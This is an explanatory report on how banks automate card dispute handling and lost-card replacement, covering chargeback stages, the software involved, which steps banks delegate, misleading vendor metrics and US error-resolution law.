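# Automated dispute resolution and card replacement in banks: what is delegated to AI systems, within what limits, and with what risks

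## How card disputes and card replacement work

In automated dispute resolution, software takes a bank customer's complaint about a card payment, decides whether the customer should get the money back, and moves the money. In automated card replacement, software blocks and replaces a lost, stolen or copied card. Bank employees used to do all of this by telephone and on paper, and in many banks they still do part of it. AI systems can now hold a conversation and operate a bank's internal tools, so a bank could in principle run either process from start to finish without an employee.

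### The parties to a card payment

A card payment involves five parties: the customer, the bank that issued the card (the "issuer"), the merchant, the merchant's bank (the "acquirer"), and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The acquirer collects card payments on the merchant's behalf. The network carries messages and money between the two banks and writes the rules that both follow.

Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains that most payments happen in two stages. The first is authorisation, when the merchant's bank sends a request through the network at the moment of purchase and the issuer approves or declines it. The second is clearing, usually within a day, when the merchant's bank sends the final details and the issuer posts the charge to the customer's account. Disputes can arise because a merchant can get approval for one amount and then submit another,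 or submit the same sale twice.

### A $60 dispute, step by step

Suppose a customer finds a $60 debit card charge from an online shop she does not recognise. She could write to the shop, but Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026), produced by Javelin Strategy & Research, reports that consumers go straight to the issuer in 75% of disputes.

When a cardholder disputes a $60 payment, the issuer first checks whether there is anything to dispute by asking her what happened and looking up the payment. Some complaints end here because the shop bills under a different name from the one it trades under, and she remembers the purchase once she sees the details. If she still denies making the purchase, the issuer records a claim and gives it a reason code, the card network's number for that type of complaint. The issuer may also put $60 of its own money in her account while it investigates. The law sets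 when it must pay this provisional credit.

The next step is the chargeback, in which the network takes the payment back from the merchant's bank. Mastercard usually holds the chargeback first. Its *Dispute Resolution Cycle* describes a "collaboration" stage, in which the system alerts the merchant's bank so that the merchant can settle early. The merchant has 72 hours to do so, according to *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, ServiceNow's manual for a dispute-handling product it sells to banks. If the merchant does not settle, the chargeback goes ahead and the network automatically moves $60 from the merchant's bank to the issuer, before anyone has judged who is right. The merchant's bank then deducts the sum from the merchant.

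The merchant can accept the loss or reply with evidence, a step that Mastercard calls the second presentment. A reply moves the $60 back again. The issuer must then give up or take the case to pre-arbitration, which is one more exchange between the banks, and then to arbitration, where the card network decides the case. A merchant's bank loses a pre-arbitration case if it ignores it for 30 days, but an arbitration case it ignores for 10 days goes to Mastercard for a ruling. Mastercard considers the merits and whether each side followed the procedure, and it can charge filing fees and penalties for technical violations. The loser has 45 days to appeal.

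| Stage on Mastercard's network | Who is $60 short afterwards |
|---|---|
| The payment posts | Customer |
| The issuer gives provisional credit | Issuer |
| First chargeback | Merchant |
| Second presentment | Issuer |
| Pre-arbitration and arbitration | Issuer, until the merchant's bank accepts or the network rules |
| The issuer wins | Merchant |
| The issuer loses | Issuer, or the customer if the issuer may reverse the credit |

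The network's ruling in the last row settles which bank pays. What the issuer owes its own customer is a separate decision governed by law, so an issuer can lose the chargeback and still have to refund the customer.

Visa uses a shorter process for fraud and authorisation disputes. Visa (2016) announced that it would decide these automatically, based on its rules, and that the merchant's side could challenge a decision only under certain conditions, for example by showing that it had already refunded the customer. Simple automated decisions have therefore been part of Visa's dispute process for about ten years.

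### Three kinds of dispute

Visa and Mastercard each sort disputes into four categories: fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Authorisation failures and processing errors can be treated as one category when deciding what software can handle, because both are mistakes in handling the payment and can be settled with the same sort of record.

The first kind is the unauthorised payment, which the customer denies making or allowing anyone else to make. In a shop, technical records are strong evidence. Under Visa's guidelines, a merchant facing a claim of counterfeit-card fraud should show that the terminal read the card's chip, and should accept the dispute if the sale did not take place at a chip terminal. Online there is no chip to read, so the evidence is circumstantial. Our $60 merchant could show that the customer passed Visa's online authentication check at the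 time of purchase. Failing that, it could point to two earlier payments, settled between 120 and 365 days before the dispute, that the issuer never reported as fraud and that share identifying data with the disputed one. At least two items must match, and one of them must be the device or the internet address; the other can be a login or a delivery address. Merchants can also send photographs or emails that link the customer to the goods. None of this evidence obliges the issuer to conclude that the customer took part in the payment.

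Processing errors are easier to resolve because receipts and transaction logs settle nearly all of them, and a program can compare two logs as well as a person can. In these cases, the merchant charged twice, entered the wrong amount, used the wrong currency or charged the card for something the customer had already paid for in cash. Mastercard also counts it as a processing error when a cash machine debits an account but dispenses nothing (Visa classes this as a consumer dispute). The main evidence is then the machine's record of what it dispensed.

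In a dispute with a merchant, the customer agrees that she made the payment but complains about what she got for it. The goods never came, or they were broken or fake, or the merchant kept billing her after she cancelled. Proof of delivery can answer the first complaint. The others may depend on how the merchant worded its refund policy, whether the customer saw it before paying, or how good a car repair was. For questions of quality, Visa's guidelines suggest that the merchant may need a neutral third party's opinion. *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that cancelled recurring payments such as subscriptions and memberships made up 40% of all disputes on general purpose credit cards in 2024. In Javelin's consumer survey, problems with delivery were the most common complaint, closely followed by fraud and unrecognised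 charges, but the survey also covered debit cards and included complaints that never became chargebacks.

An issuer cannot always tell from a customer's description of events which kind of dispute it has. A customer who reports fraud may sincerely believe it, having forgotten a subscription, or may be lying to avoid paying. The lie is first-party fraud, which means a false or exaggerated claim by the genuine customer. The industry's looser term, "friendly fraud", covers both cases, so figures for friendly fraud overstate dishonesty. An issuer trying to identify dishonest customers would want to know how often each customer disputes payments, but 20% of the financial institutions in Javelin's study do not track this.

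### Replacing a lost card

A customer who cannot find her card reports it in the app, by chat or by phone. The issuer checks that the report comes from her, then freezes the card. The card number still exists, but the issuer declines new purchases on it. If she finds the card, she or the bank can lift the freeze in seconds.

When an issuer cancels a card, it permanently closes the number, and a merchant who tries to charge it gets a refusal. Under Visa's rules, a merchant who forces a payment through after a refusal has to accept the resulting dispute. Cancelling also interrupts every subscription that bills the old number, unless the network's updating service passes the new one to the merchant.

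The issuer then creates a new card number, expiry date and security code, normally on the same account. Some issuers load the new card into the customer's phone at once so that she can pay while she waits for the plastic one. The issuer posts the plastic card to the address on file, and she activates it when it arrives, typically in the app or by using it with her PIN. Issuers require activation because thieves steal cards from the post. The networks call a card that never reached its owner "not received as issued", and Visa handles fraud on such cards under the same condition as fraud on lost and stolen ones.

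A case often involves both a dispute and a card replacement. If a thief used the card before the freeze, the issuer has to go through the recent payments with the customer and open a dispute for each one she did not make. If the thief paid at a terminal that could not read the chip or take a PIN, the merchant often bears the loss. A customer who disputes an unauthorised online payment usually needs a new card, since somebody else has her card number.

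Some mistakes in this process do much more harm than others. A needless freeze causes a brief, awkward delay at a till, and a needless cancellation can leave someone without a working card for days. Sending a new card to an address that a criminal supplied is far worse, because the criminal can then spend from the account.

### Volume and cost

According to Visa (2026), the network processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Visa's *Enhancing dispute-resolution processes* (2024) put the increase between 2019 and 2023 at 47%. If both figures count the same thing, disputes reached about 115 million in 2023 and have since fallen.

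*The state of chargebacks* (2025) includes an estimate by the research firm Datos Insights that chargebacks across all card networks will rise 24%, from 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028. The CFPB reports that US cardholders disputed $9.8 billion of credit card charges in 2024, and that $5.9 billion of that ended in chargebacks. The disputed amount was about 27 cents for every $100 of the $3.6 trillion in purchases. Few payments are disputed, but the total number of disputes is very large, and companies like to automate this sort of work.

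Handling costs have the same effect. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?* puts the cost to a US financial institution at $9.08 to $10.32 per dispute, about a sixth of the $60 in our example. Merchants told Javelin that each chargeback costs them $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal work, together more than twice the $60. Many small disputes are not worth fighting for either side. Visa's 2024 paper notes that some institutions set a write-off limit and routinely accept claims below it without a full review, but warns that this can raise their dispute costs.

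Automation may also be increasing the number of disputes. Javelin argues that automated reporting, which banks and merchants introduced to save money and time, has made disputes easier to file and so may encourage friendly fraud. The evidence is mostly opinion, with 77% of merchants thinking disputing is too easy and 83% of issuers attributing the growth in disputes to customers' awareness of the process. But consumers do have an incentive to file, since by Javelin's account they win nine cases in ten.

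### Three kinds of software

A rules engine applies if-then conditions that people wrote in advance. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* describes a typical example, which comes loaded with Visa's reason codes, the questions to ask the customer and the time limits (120 days for a fraud dispute, 75 for a missing authorisation). For the $60 claim, such a program can check the deadline, pick the code and pay the claim if it falls under the write-off limit. If a customer answers that a missing card was stolen, it can block the card and order a new one. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an employee can trace that answer to a particular rule. The program cannot process a rambling letter from a merchant unless a person or another program first turns it into data fields.

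A predictive model learns from past cases to produce a score, such as the probability that a claim is false or that a request for a new card comes from an impostor. Visa sells issuers a tool of this type, Dispute Intelligence, which uses data from across its network to help employees judge individual cases. Someone at the bank has to choose the score above which a claim goes to an investigator, and that choice determines how many honest customers will have to wait.

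A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that converses with the customer and also acts through software tools, such as those that list recent payments, freeze a card or post a credit. The code around the model, called its harness, determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what checks apply before an action takes effect. (In the industry's documents, "agent" often means a human employee, as in Visa's description of Dispute Intelligence.) Suppose a customer can't find her card and sees a $60 charge from a shop she has never heard of. A form would make her choose between two menus. A language-model agent can freeze the card, ask about the other payments that day, open the dispute and order the replacement in one conversation, but it can also misunderstand her or act differently on the same facts another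 day.

A language model can be useful without being an agent in this sense. Visa's Dispute Doc Analyzer, for example, summarises a merchant's documents for the issuer's analysts, who make the decision. One system can also combine all three kinds of software, with an agent handling the conversation, a model scoring the claim and a rules engine applying the deadlines and limits.

Merchants can also automate their side of a dispute. Albu (2026), in *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants*, describes a Visa service that lets merchants decide complaints automatically and issue refunds in real time, before the complaints become chargebacks. If the issuer's side is automated as well, a $60 dispute can be resolved without an employee at either company reading it. Contested cases tend to get more human attention. In ServiceNow's Mastercard workflow, for example, an employee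 reads the merchant's reply and decides whether to accept it or take the case further.

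## What a bank hands over and what it keeps

A bank that calls its dispute process automated may mean that a chatbot records complaints for employees to decide, or that software refuses claims without any employee reading them. Suppliers use the same word for both, so comparing banks requires splitting the process into steps and identifying whether a person or software does each one.

### Five steps

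A dispute goes through the same five steps whether people or software do the work.

1. Taking the claim: hearing the customer's account, asking follow-up questions and opening a case.
2. Gathering evidence: looking up the payment, collecting documents from the customer and the merchant, and noticing what is missing.
3. Recommending: proposing an outcome that has no effect until somebody adopts it.
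4. Deciding: settling what the bank will do.
5. Executing: doing it, for example by posting a credit, filing a chargeback, sending a refusal or ordering a new card.

A bank delegates a step when software carries it out and no employee has to act before the result takes effect. It can delegate almost any combination of steps. If an employee decides to refund the $60 from our earlier example and a program posts the credit, the bank has delegated the execution but kept the decision. In other cases, software decides the outcome and an employee only enters it.

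A bank that keeps the final decision can still hand over some of the judgement. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that she thought she had cancelled a subscription, and the chatbot files this as fraud. The bank will then use the questions, evidence and deadline for fraud. The employee who decides the case a week later may never learn what the customer said.

### No employee before the decision takes effect

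In the strict sense, "without human involvement" means that no employee acts on a case between the customer's complaint and the decision taking effect. Banks and suppliers also use this phrase, or similar ones, for arrangements in which employees take part.

In some banks, an employee must approve or override each recommendation before the bank acts on it. The value of this review depends on how much time she has and what information she can see. If she accepts 99 recommendations in 100, either the software is very good or she has stopped reading them, and the bank can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

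Checking a random sample of closed cases lets the bank estimate how often its software errs. But the decisions have already taken effect, and the check does little for a customer whose claim the software wrongly refused. If employees review 2% of closed cases, there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone will look at hers.

Many banks let software complete ordinary cases without human involvement and give employees only the exceptions. They usually also let the software decide which cases are exceptions. It therefore will not pass an employee a claim that looks routine, even if it handles that claim wrongly.

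### What makes a task consequential

A task is consequential if a mistake in it can move money, lock a customer out of her account or deny her something she has a right to. The harder the mistake is to undo, the more consequential the task.

A card freeze stops the customer from using the card, but a mistaken one usually does little harm because the customer can lift it in the app. It is worse for someone abroad with one card and a dead phone. Failing to freeze a stolen card is a more serious mistake, since the thief can go on spending, so it is reasonable to let software freeze cards on fairly weak evidence.

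The bank pays a $15 refund with its own money. If the claim was false, the bank loses at most $15, and no honest customer is worse off. One such mistake is trivial, but these mistakes start to matter when people learn that $15 claims always succeed.

Refusing a $900 claim is easily the most serious of the three actions, but a bank that ranked them by the money they move would put it last. It moves no money, and the system's log records only that the software sent a message. If a criminal did make the payment, the customer has lost $900 that the bank may owe her, and the mistake stands until she contests it. Some customers will take the refusal as final and give up.

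By rough arithmetic, the last two differ widely in how many extra errors would cancel the saving from delegation. A generous assumption is that delegating the decision saves the bank the whole $10 or so it spends handling a dispute. For $15 refunds, the bank would then break even if the software wrongly paid two more claims in every three than an employee would. For $900 refusals, the saving is gone once the software wrongly refuses about one more claim in 90 than an employee would. The bank may not feel that loss, though, because the customer bears it.

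### Tools that leave the decision to an employee

Card networks and software suppliers mostly sell issuers help with the first three steps. Visa announced six dispute tools in April 2026, three of them for merchants. Order Insight shows the details of a payment so that a confused customer may recognise it, and merchants can now use it to send banks evidence of earlier undisputed purchases. The Visa Dispute Resolution Network, then in a pilot, helps merchants settle complaints before they become disputes. Dispute Recovery Manager uses generative AI to write the merchant's reply to a chargeback and predicts whether the reply will win.

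The other three serve the banks. Dispute Intelligence and Dispute Doc Analyzer, the scoring and summarising tools described earlier, cover evidence and part of the recommendation, and an analyst decides. For merchants' banks, Doc Analyzer also fills in the response questionnaires. Visa Dispute Case Manager puts disputes from several card networks on one platform "from intake to resolution", but that description doesn't specify who decides. Because both sides are sold these tools, a merchant's model can write a reply that an issuer's model then summarises. The analyst may decide without having read anything the merchant's staff wrote.

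ServiceNow expanded its alliance with Visa in January 2025. Their joint dispute system will not use AI agents to resolve disputes, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*. The agents analyse data for an employee, following instructions that each bank writes, and make a recommendation. Visa advertises the system as automating intake, while the ServiceNow executive Vidya Balakrishnan claims in the same article that AI "can automate the whole intake and resolution process".

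The data include how many disputes the customer has filed, other details of her history with the bank and what Balakrishnan calls "consumer sentiment". If that means her mood, it is strange evidence, because an angry customer is no more or less likely to have made the disputed payment. Balakrishnan told American Banker that banks were starting to use the product, but ServiceNow did not name them.

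BMO, a large Canadian bank, also keeps its employees between the software and the customer. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) reports that on 6 November the bank announced AI Agent Assist, which is for employees who help clients with credit card transactions. In American Banker's *How BMO's chief AI officer is building trust in AI models*, that officer, Kristin Milchanowski, explained that if a model's performance slips, people take over so that the work isn't interrupted, and the bank retrains the model or finds another fix. This fallback works only while the bank employs enough people who know the job.

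*Yonder resolves disputes 150% faster with AI agents* is the most detailed account of a dispute workflow. It was published by Gradient Labs, a supplier to the British card company Yonder. Gradient Labs reports that before Yonder adopted the agents, a specialist copied each customer's conversation into an AI assistant, waited for it to classify the dispute and draft a reply, and pasted the results back. The specialist repeated these steps when the customer answered. The cycle took five to seven days on average and up to nine when volumes rose.

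Now one language-model agent questions the customer while a second classifies the dispute and compares the evidence with the card network's requirements. If a screenshot lacks the delivery date, the first agent asks for a better one in the same conversation. The second agent then writes up the case and recommends an outcome. A specialist approves or overrides the recommendation and submits the case. Disputes now close in about two days. Antony Atkins, Yonder's senior escalations manager, says cases that took "the best part of a week to decide now take a day".

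Gradient Labs describes this as an opportunity to "fully automate dispute investigations end-to-end", with agents that act "without human oversight". That is true of the investigation (steps one to three), but Yonder's specialists still make the decision and submit the case. Yonder plans to hand the submission to the agent next. This example is useful evidence because the customer got her answer in less than half the time without the bank delegating the decision.

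### Software that decides

Some products can handle more of the process if the bank lets them. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes Pega Smart Dispute, a system that predicts how likely a dispute is to pass a card network's validation rules. A bank might let the software process disputes that are likely to pass and give the others to its staff. All five steps could then run without an employee for the disputes the software processes.

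The system predicts whether the network will accept the chargeback, not whether the customer is telling the truth or what the bank owes her. A false claim with the right code and documents could therefore score higher than an honest claim from a customer who kept no receipts.

Quavo, an American supplier, makes the largest claim. It says in its announcement of Aria that the product can autonomously handle intake, investigation, recovery from the merchant and resolution, automating "up to 90% of casework" and escalating exceptions (Quavo, 2026). By that description, employees see only the exceptions. In the same announcement, Quavo also says that Aria works alongside dispute teams and guides their decisions, so a bank could presumably buy it and still approve every case.

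Quavo also lists a 70% decrease in financial losses. A bank could achieve this by winning more chargebacks, catching more false claims or refusing more honest ones, which customers would see very differently. Quavo also lists "100% regulatory compliance" but doesn't explain how this was measured.

Card replacement is more fully automated than dispute resolution. Gradient Labs' *Freeze and replace a lost card* describes how an AI agent handles a request without involving the bank's staff. The agent verifies the customer, freezes the card, orders a new one to the address on file and logs what it did. If the customer mentions payments they don't recognise, it can open a dispute in the same conversation.

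At least one bank runs something like this at scale. Gradient Labs' *The largest AI agent deployment in banking* describes an unnamed European digital bank with around 10 million users. The bank started the agent on simple questions, then added blocked payments, lost cards and transaction disputes. Card replacement was then the first multi-step task it let the agent carry out on an account. The agent verifies the account, checks for active fraud flags and confirms the delivery details. By the supplier's count, it did this 10,000 times in under a year "without human touch". For those cases the bank delegated all five steps. For disputes, the supplier reports only that the agent was "handling" them, which could mean anything from taking a claim to paying it.

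The Dutch digital bank bunq, which has 20 million users, uses an assistant called Finn. Anthropic, which supplies the model, reports in *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* that Finn investigates transaction disputes (step two) autonomously and that bunq has automated over 80% of its support tickets. Here too, it is unclear from the case study whether the assistant also decides disputes.

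Rolf Njor Jensen, technology chief of the Nordic digital bank Lunar, told the Swedish business site Realtid that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a person. He also said that the AI may not act autonomously and that people control every critical step, especially in money laundering checks and transaction monitoring. Both statements can be true if most sessions involve answering a question rather than making a decision.

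| Deployment | What software does | What employees do |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's tools for issuers | Evidence, part of the recommendation | Decide |
| ServiceNow and Visa's system | Intake, evidence, recommendation | Decide |
| Yonder | Intake, evidence, recommendation | Approve or override, then submit |
| Pega Smart Dispute | Up to all five steps, in cases the bank selects | The remaining cases |
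| Quavo's Aria | All five steps, by the supplier's account | Exceptions |
| European digital bank, card replacement | All five steps | Cases that need human judgement |
| bunq, disputes | Intake and evidence; the rest is unclear | Unclear |
| Lunar, customer support | Answers most customers | Control critical steps |

No named bank in this table has announced that its software refuses card claims on its own. That may be because banks don't do it, or because announcing it would be bad publicity. In The Business Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking*, Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at DBS in Singapore, says he expects a move from rules that "execute known steps" to AI that reasons, plans and acts across a whole workflow. He says this changes accountability for work as well as its speed. He was speaking about the bank in general, not about disputes.

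### Contained, automated, resolved

Several of these companies report a figure of about 80%, but the figures measure different things. At Lunar, it is the share of sessions that ended without a person. At bunq, it is the share of support tickets that the bank calls automated. At Yonder, it is the "one-touch rate", the share of disputes that reach the specialists with all their evidence, so every case in that 80% goes to a person.

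A contained conversation is one in which the customer never reached an employee, whether she got what she wanted or hung up. "Automated" usually means that software did the work, but that can be a whole case or only some of its tasks. Quavo's figure of 90% of "casework" could mean that nine cases in ten need no employee, or that every case takes a tenth of the effort it used to. A resolved case should be one where the customer's problem is over, but the supplier's system often counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing.

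Suppose 100 customers contact a bank's AI agent about a charge, and 20 of them reach an employee. The bank could truthfully report a containment rate of 80%. If 15 of the other 80 give up and 10 leave wrongly believing that the agent opened a claim, only 55 get what they came for. A system that counts closed chats as resolved would still report a resolution rate of 80%.

A customer can leave a chat falsely believing that a dispute has been opened. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* retells a complaint, collected by the CFPB, from an American who disputed a transaction by chat. An agent promised to open the dispute and said he would have a provisional credit within 48 hours. Nothing happened, and a second agent told him that the first had never opened the dispute. The second agent made the same promise but could not give him a case number. After another 48 hours he was talking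 to a third. Whether the agents were people or programs, the first chat would have counted as a success in any figures based on how chats end.

Replicant sells voice agents, but its *Can AI Agents Handle Credit Card Dispute and Fraud Claim Calls?* (2026) warns buyers to be sceptical of containment because it does not show whether anyone filed the claim correctly. It suggests counting how often an analyst calls the customer back for missing information. Other companies use their terms more loosely. Anthropic's *Customer story* on Gradient Labs calls the supplier's 80–90% "customer support automation", while Gradient Labs calls the same range a resolution rate, reached in mature deployments after starting at 60%.

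Gradient Labs reports that the agent at the European bank resolved over 280,000 conversations and served about half a million customers, figures that look less impressive when compared. If both cover the same period, the agent resolved roughly 56 conversations for every 100 customers. If some customers came back, it resolved fewer than 56 of every 100 conversations. The agent mostly talked with customers, and the 10,000 card replacements would be about 4% of the resolved conversations.

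Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. Jensen told Realtid that 70% of the sessions Lunar's AI finishes get the top rating, a better result than when human agents answered everything. But the AI's score covers only the sessions it could finish alone, which were probably the easy ones, while the human agents' score included hard questions too. A fair comparison would use the same mix of questions for both.

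### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned its staffing around such a figure. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot", a decision it later reversed. The bot sorted incoming calls, according to Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, so it belongs at the very start of step one. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* mentions a claim that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

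The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that staff instead saw call volumes rising, managers offering overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union is a party to the dispute, but the bank reversed the cuts in August. A spokesperson told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, in *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could stay, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

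The bank's own figure only weakly supported the cuts. Two thousand calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs. Even at 15 minutes a call, the top of Replicant's range for a dispute call, that is 11 hours of work a week per job. Both sides' counts may have been right, since a bot can remove 2,000 calls while other causes add more.

The bank's apology was about the jobs, not the bot, so the episode isn't evidence that the bot sorted calls badly. Information Age adds that Klarna, the Swedish payments company, rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots. In both cases managers overestimated how much work the software had taken over. That mistake is different from letting software make bad decisions, but it can lead to it, because a bank that has dismissed its investigators has nobody to handle the exceptions.

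### The case for delegating the decision

The argument for letting software decide disputes rests on four premises:

1. Claims are many and the deadlines are fixed.
2. Records are enough to decide most of them.
3. Software decides those claims at least as well as employees do.
4. The bank can find and reverse the software's errors.

Banks receive many disputes, and Replicant estimates that each call takes an employee 10 to 15 minutes. Calls also surge at times, for example after criminals break into a merchant's systems, and a bank can't hire investigators for just two weeks. At Yonder, these surges used to increase processing time by a third. Lindsay Hooks of the consultancy Cornerstone Advisors told American Banker that banks have often managed claims with spreadsheets or outsourced them entirely, and that these older methods can't keep up with first-party fraud.

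But all this shows only that a bank needs help with the work, most of which comes before the decision. Replicant describes the dispute call as almost entirely data collection. Yonder's specialists still decide every case, and they got faster mainly because they now receive complete cases. A bank that is missing its deadlines could delegate the first three steps and see whether that is enough to meet them.

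To defend the second premise, supporters can point to how the card networks already work. Chaira Mekkaoui, of the consultancy Redbridge, writes that issuers used to weigh the cardholder's word and their own fraud signals, and tended to refund. Increasingly they check whether the merchant's data match a pattern of earlier, trusted purchases, which a program can do. Supporters can also cite Yonder, where four disputes in five reach the specialists with everything the card network asks for.

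Even complete evidence does not always settle a case. Mekkaoui points out that European customers now have to authenticate most online payments, which prevents many purely fraudulent claims. First-party fraud makes up a larger share of the remaining claims, and to detect it the issuer has to judge intent. Records can show that the payment came from the customer's phone and that a parcel arrived, but they may not show whether her son was using the phone or what was in the parcel. A match under the networks' rules also does not determine what the issuer owes its own customer.

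The number of claims this affects is uncertain. It has little effect on disputes over processing errors, but a dispute over a cancelled subscription may depend on an email that the merchant has and the issuer has never seen.

Suppliers offer more numbers for the third premise than for the others, but less evidence. Before launch, the European bank graded its agent's output against its own quality criteria. Gradient Labs reports that the agent scored 98%, above the 95% the bank requires of its staff. But the score covers all kinds of support conversations, many about subscription tiers, and a polite, compliant and clear reply can still refuse a valid claim. To test the premise properly, a bank would give software and employees the same closed claims and compare their decisions with what later turned out to be true. Published tests of AI agents on customer service tasks come closer to this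 than quality scores do.

Suppliers disagree about whether banks should automate decisions on claims. Quavo sells a product that resolves claims. Replicant insists that nobody should automate the decision on whether a claim is valid, and that an agent should issue provisional credit only under exact conditions set by the bank. Each company's position matches what it sells, so neither is strong evidence. Replicant still draws a useful distinction by attributing the compliance risk to automating the decision rather than the intake.

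The fourth premise can make up for some weakness in the third. If the bank quickly notices and corrects every mistake, it can tolerate software that errs a little more often than its staff, which is why the $15 refund is an easy case. But when software refuses a valid claim, the bank usually finds out only if the customer complains. If the customer gives up, the closed case looks exactly like a correct refusal. When software pays a false claim, the only person who knows has good reason to keep quiet. Employees make both kinds of mistake too, but one at a time and not always in the same direction, whereas faulty software can refuse every claim of a certain type until somebody notices the pattern.

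## Paying a claim and refusing one: what the law requires

A bank in the United States can pay a customer's card claim without checking whether it is true, but it must investigate before refusing one and explain the refusal afterwards. Automating the two decisions therefore carries different risks. If a program wrongly pays a $60 claim, the bank loses $60, whereas if it refuses the claim without a proper investigation, the bank breaches federal rules, even if the customer was lying.

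Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The CFPB publishes an official commentary on each. Their dispute rules do not require a human being to investigate or decide, so the legal question is mostly how good the investigation is. (European data-protection law has separate rules on decisions that software makes alone.)

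### Paying without investigating

Write-off limits depend on banks being allowed to pay a claim without investigating it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a bank may make a final correction "without investigation" if it corrects what the customer says is wrong. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* has the same rule for credit cards, and adds that paying this way creates no presumption that an error occurred.

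The bank can skip the investigation only if it pays the full amount claimed. If a customer claims $55 and the software pays $53, the bank has refused part of her claim, and it owes her an investigation and reasons for the other $2. Even when it pays in full, the bank still has to tell her what it did, on time, and refund any interest and fees that the error caused. Provisional credit doesn't count as paying, because the bank can take it back, and taking it back is a refusal.

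### When a debit card complaint starts the clock

A bank's duties under Regulation E begin when it receives a "notice of error". According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the customer can give notice by phone or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows the payment. She has to identify herself and explain why she thinks there is an error, giving its type, date and amount if she can. She doesn't need to use a form or give her account number.

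An "error" can be an unauthorised payment, a wrong amount, a bookkeeping mistake or a cash machine that pays out too little. The term doesn't cover goods that never arrived. For that complaint, debit card customers depend mostly on the card network's chargeback rules, whereas credit card customers have a federal right to dispute the charge.

A customer who only asks whether a payment went through ("Did my $60 payment go through?") has not given notice of an error. Neither has one who reports a lost card without suggesting that anybody used it. But a request for information to find out whether there was an error does count as notice, so "What is this $60 charge?" probably starts the bank's legal time limit. A chatbot that files that question as a routine inquiry has probably made a legal mistake.

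The bank may require customers to use a particular phone number or address only if it has reasonable procedures for redirecting people who contact it another way. In the complaint described earlier, the bank's chat agents kept promising an American customer that they would open a dispute. He had probably given notice in his first chat, so the bank's deadlines would have run from that day, regardless of what its system recorded.

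Once it has notice, the bank must start investigating. It can ask for written confirmation or a signed statement, but it can't wait for either. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that the bank also can't send the customer to the merchant first, even if a card network's rules allow that.

### One debit card claim, with dates

Suppose the bank sends a statement on Friday 27 February 2026 that shows the $60 online charge. The customer has until 28 April to give notice. She phones on Monday 2 March and denies making the payment. The bank's business days are Monday to Friday.

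| Date | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Start investigating |
| 16 March (tenth business day) | Decide, or provisionally credit the $60 |
| 18 March | Tell her about the credit, if it posted it on 16 March |
| 16 April (day 45) | Finish, in an ordinary case |
| 31 May (day 90) | Finish, if the payment was a point-of-sale debit card purchase |

The 90-day limit covers mail and telephone orders as well as shop purchases, so it presumably covers this web order too. It also applies to payments started outside the United States and to payments made within 30 days after the first deposit into a new account. For those new-account payments, the limit of ten business days becomes twenty.

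Suppose the bank finishes its investigation on Tuesday 12 May. If it finds that somebody else made the payment, it must make the customer's credit final by 13 May and tell her by 15 May. If it decides that she made the payment, it must send her a written explanation by 15 May and tell her that she can request the documents it relied on.

The bank must also warn her before it takes back the $60. One permitted way is to give her five business days' notice, so if it sent a letter on 15 May, it could take the money on 22 May. If she makes the same claim again, a bank that followed all these steps has no further duty under the error rules, and she would have to sue or complain elsewhere.

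Software is good at counting days, so it can help banks avoid missing deadlines. But the timetable also gives banks a reason to refuse claims quickly, which software lets them do in seconds. A bank that refuses on 3 March never has to advance the $60.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1693f. Error resolution* lets a customer win triple damages if the bank gave no provisional credit within ten business days and either failed to investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for its conclusion. The customer can also win them if the bank knowingly reached a conclusion that its evidence could not support. Triple damages on $60 are $180, which will not deter a bank unless many customers have the same claim.

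### How much of the loss the customer bears

A customer may have to bear part of an unauthorised payment. The federal rule, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, limits her share to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft. If she takes longer, the limit is $500. If an unauthorised payment appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can be liable without limit for later payments that the bank shows an earlier report would have prevented.

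An example in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* shows how much a customer's liability depends on dates. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer notices that day but reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she is liable for $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she is liable for at most $150. A rules engine can calculate these amounts correctly if it has the date she learned of the theft, but usually only she knows that date.

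A customer's carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her card, doesn't increase her share of the loss. The bank can't charge her anything if it never gave her certain information, including a summary of her liability and a number to call, as the Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

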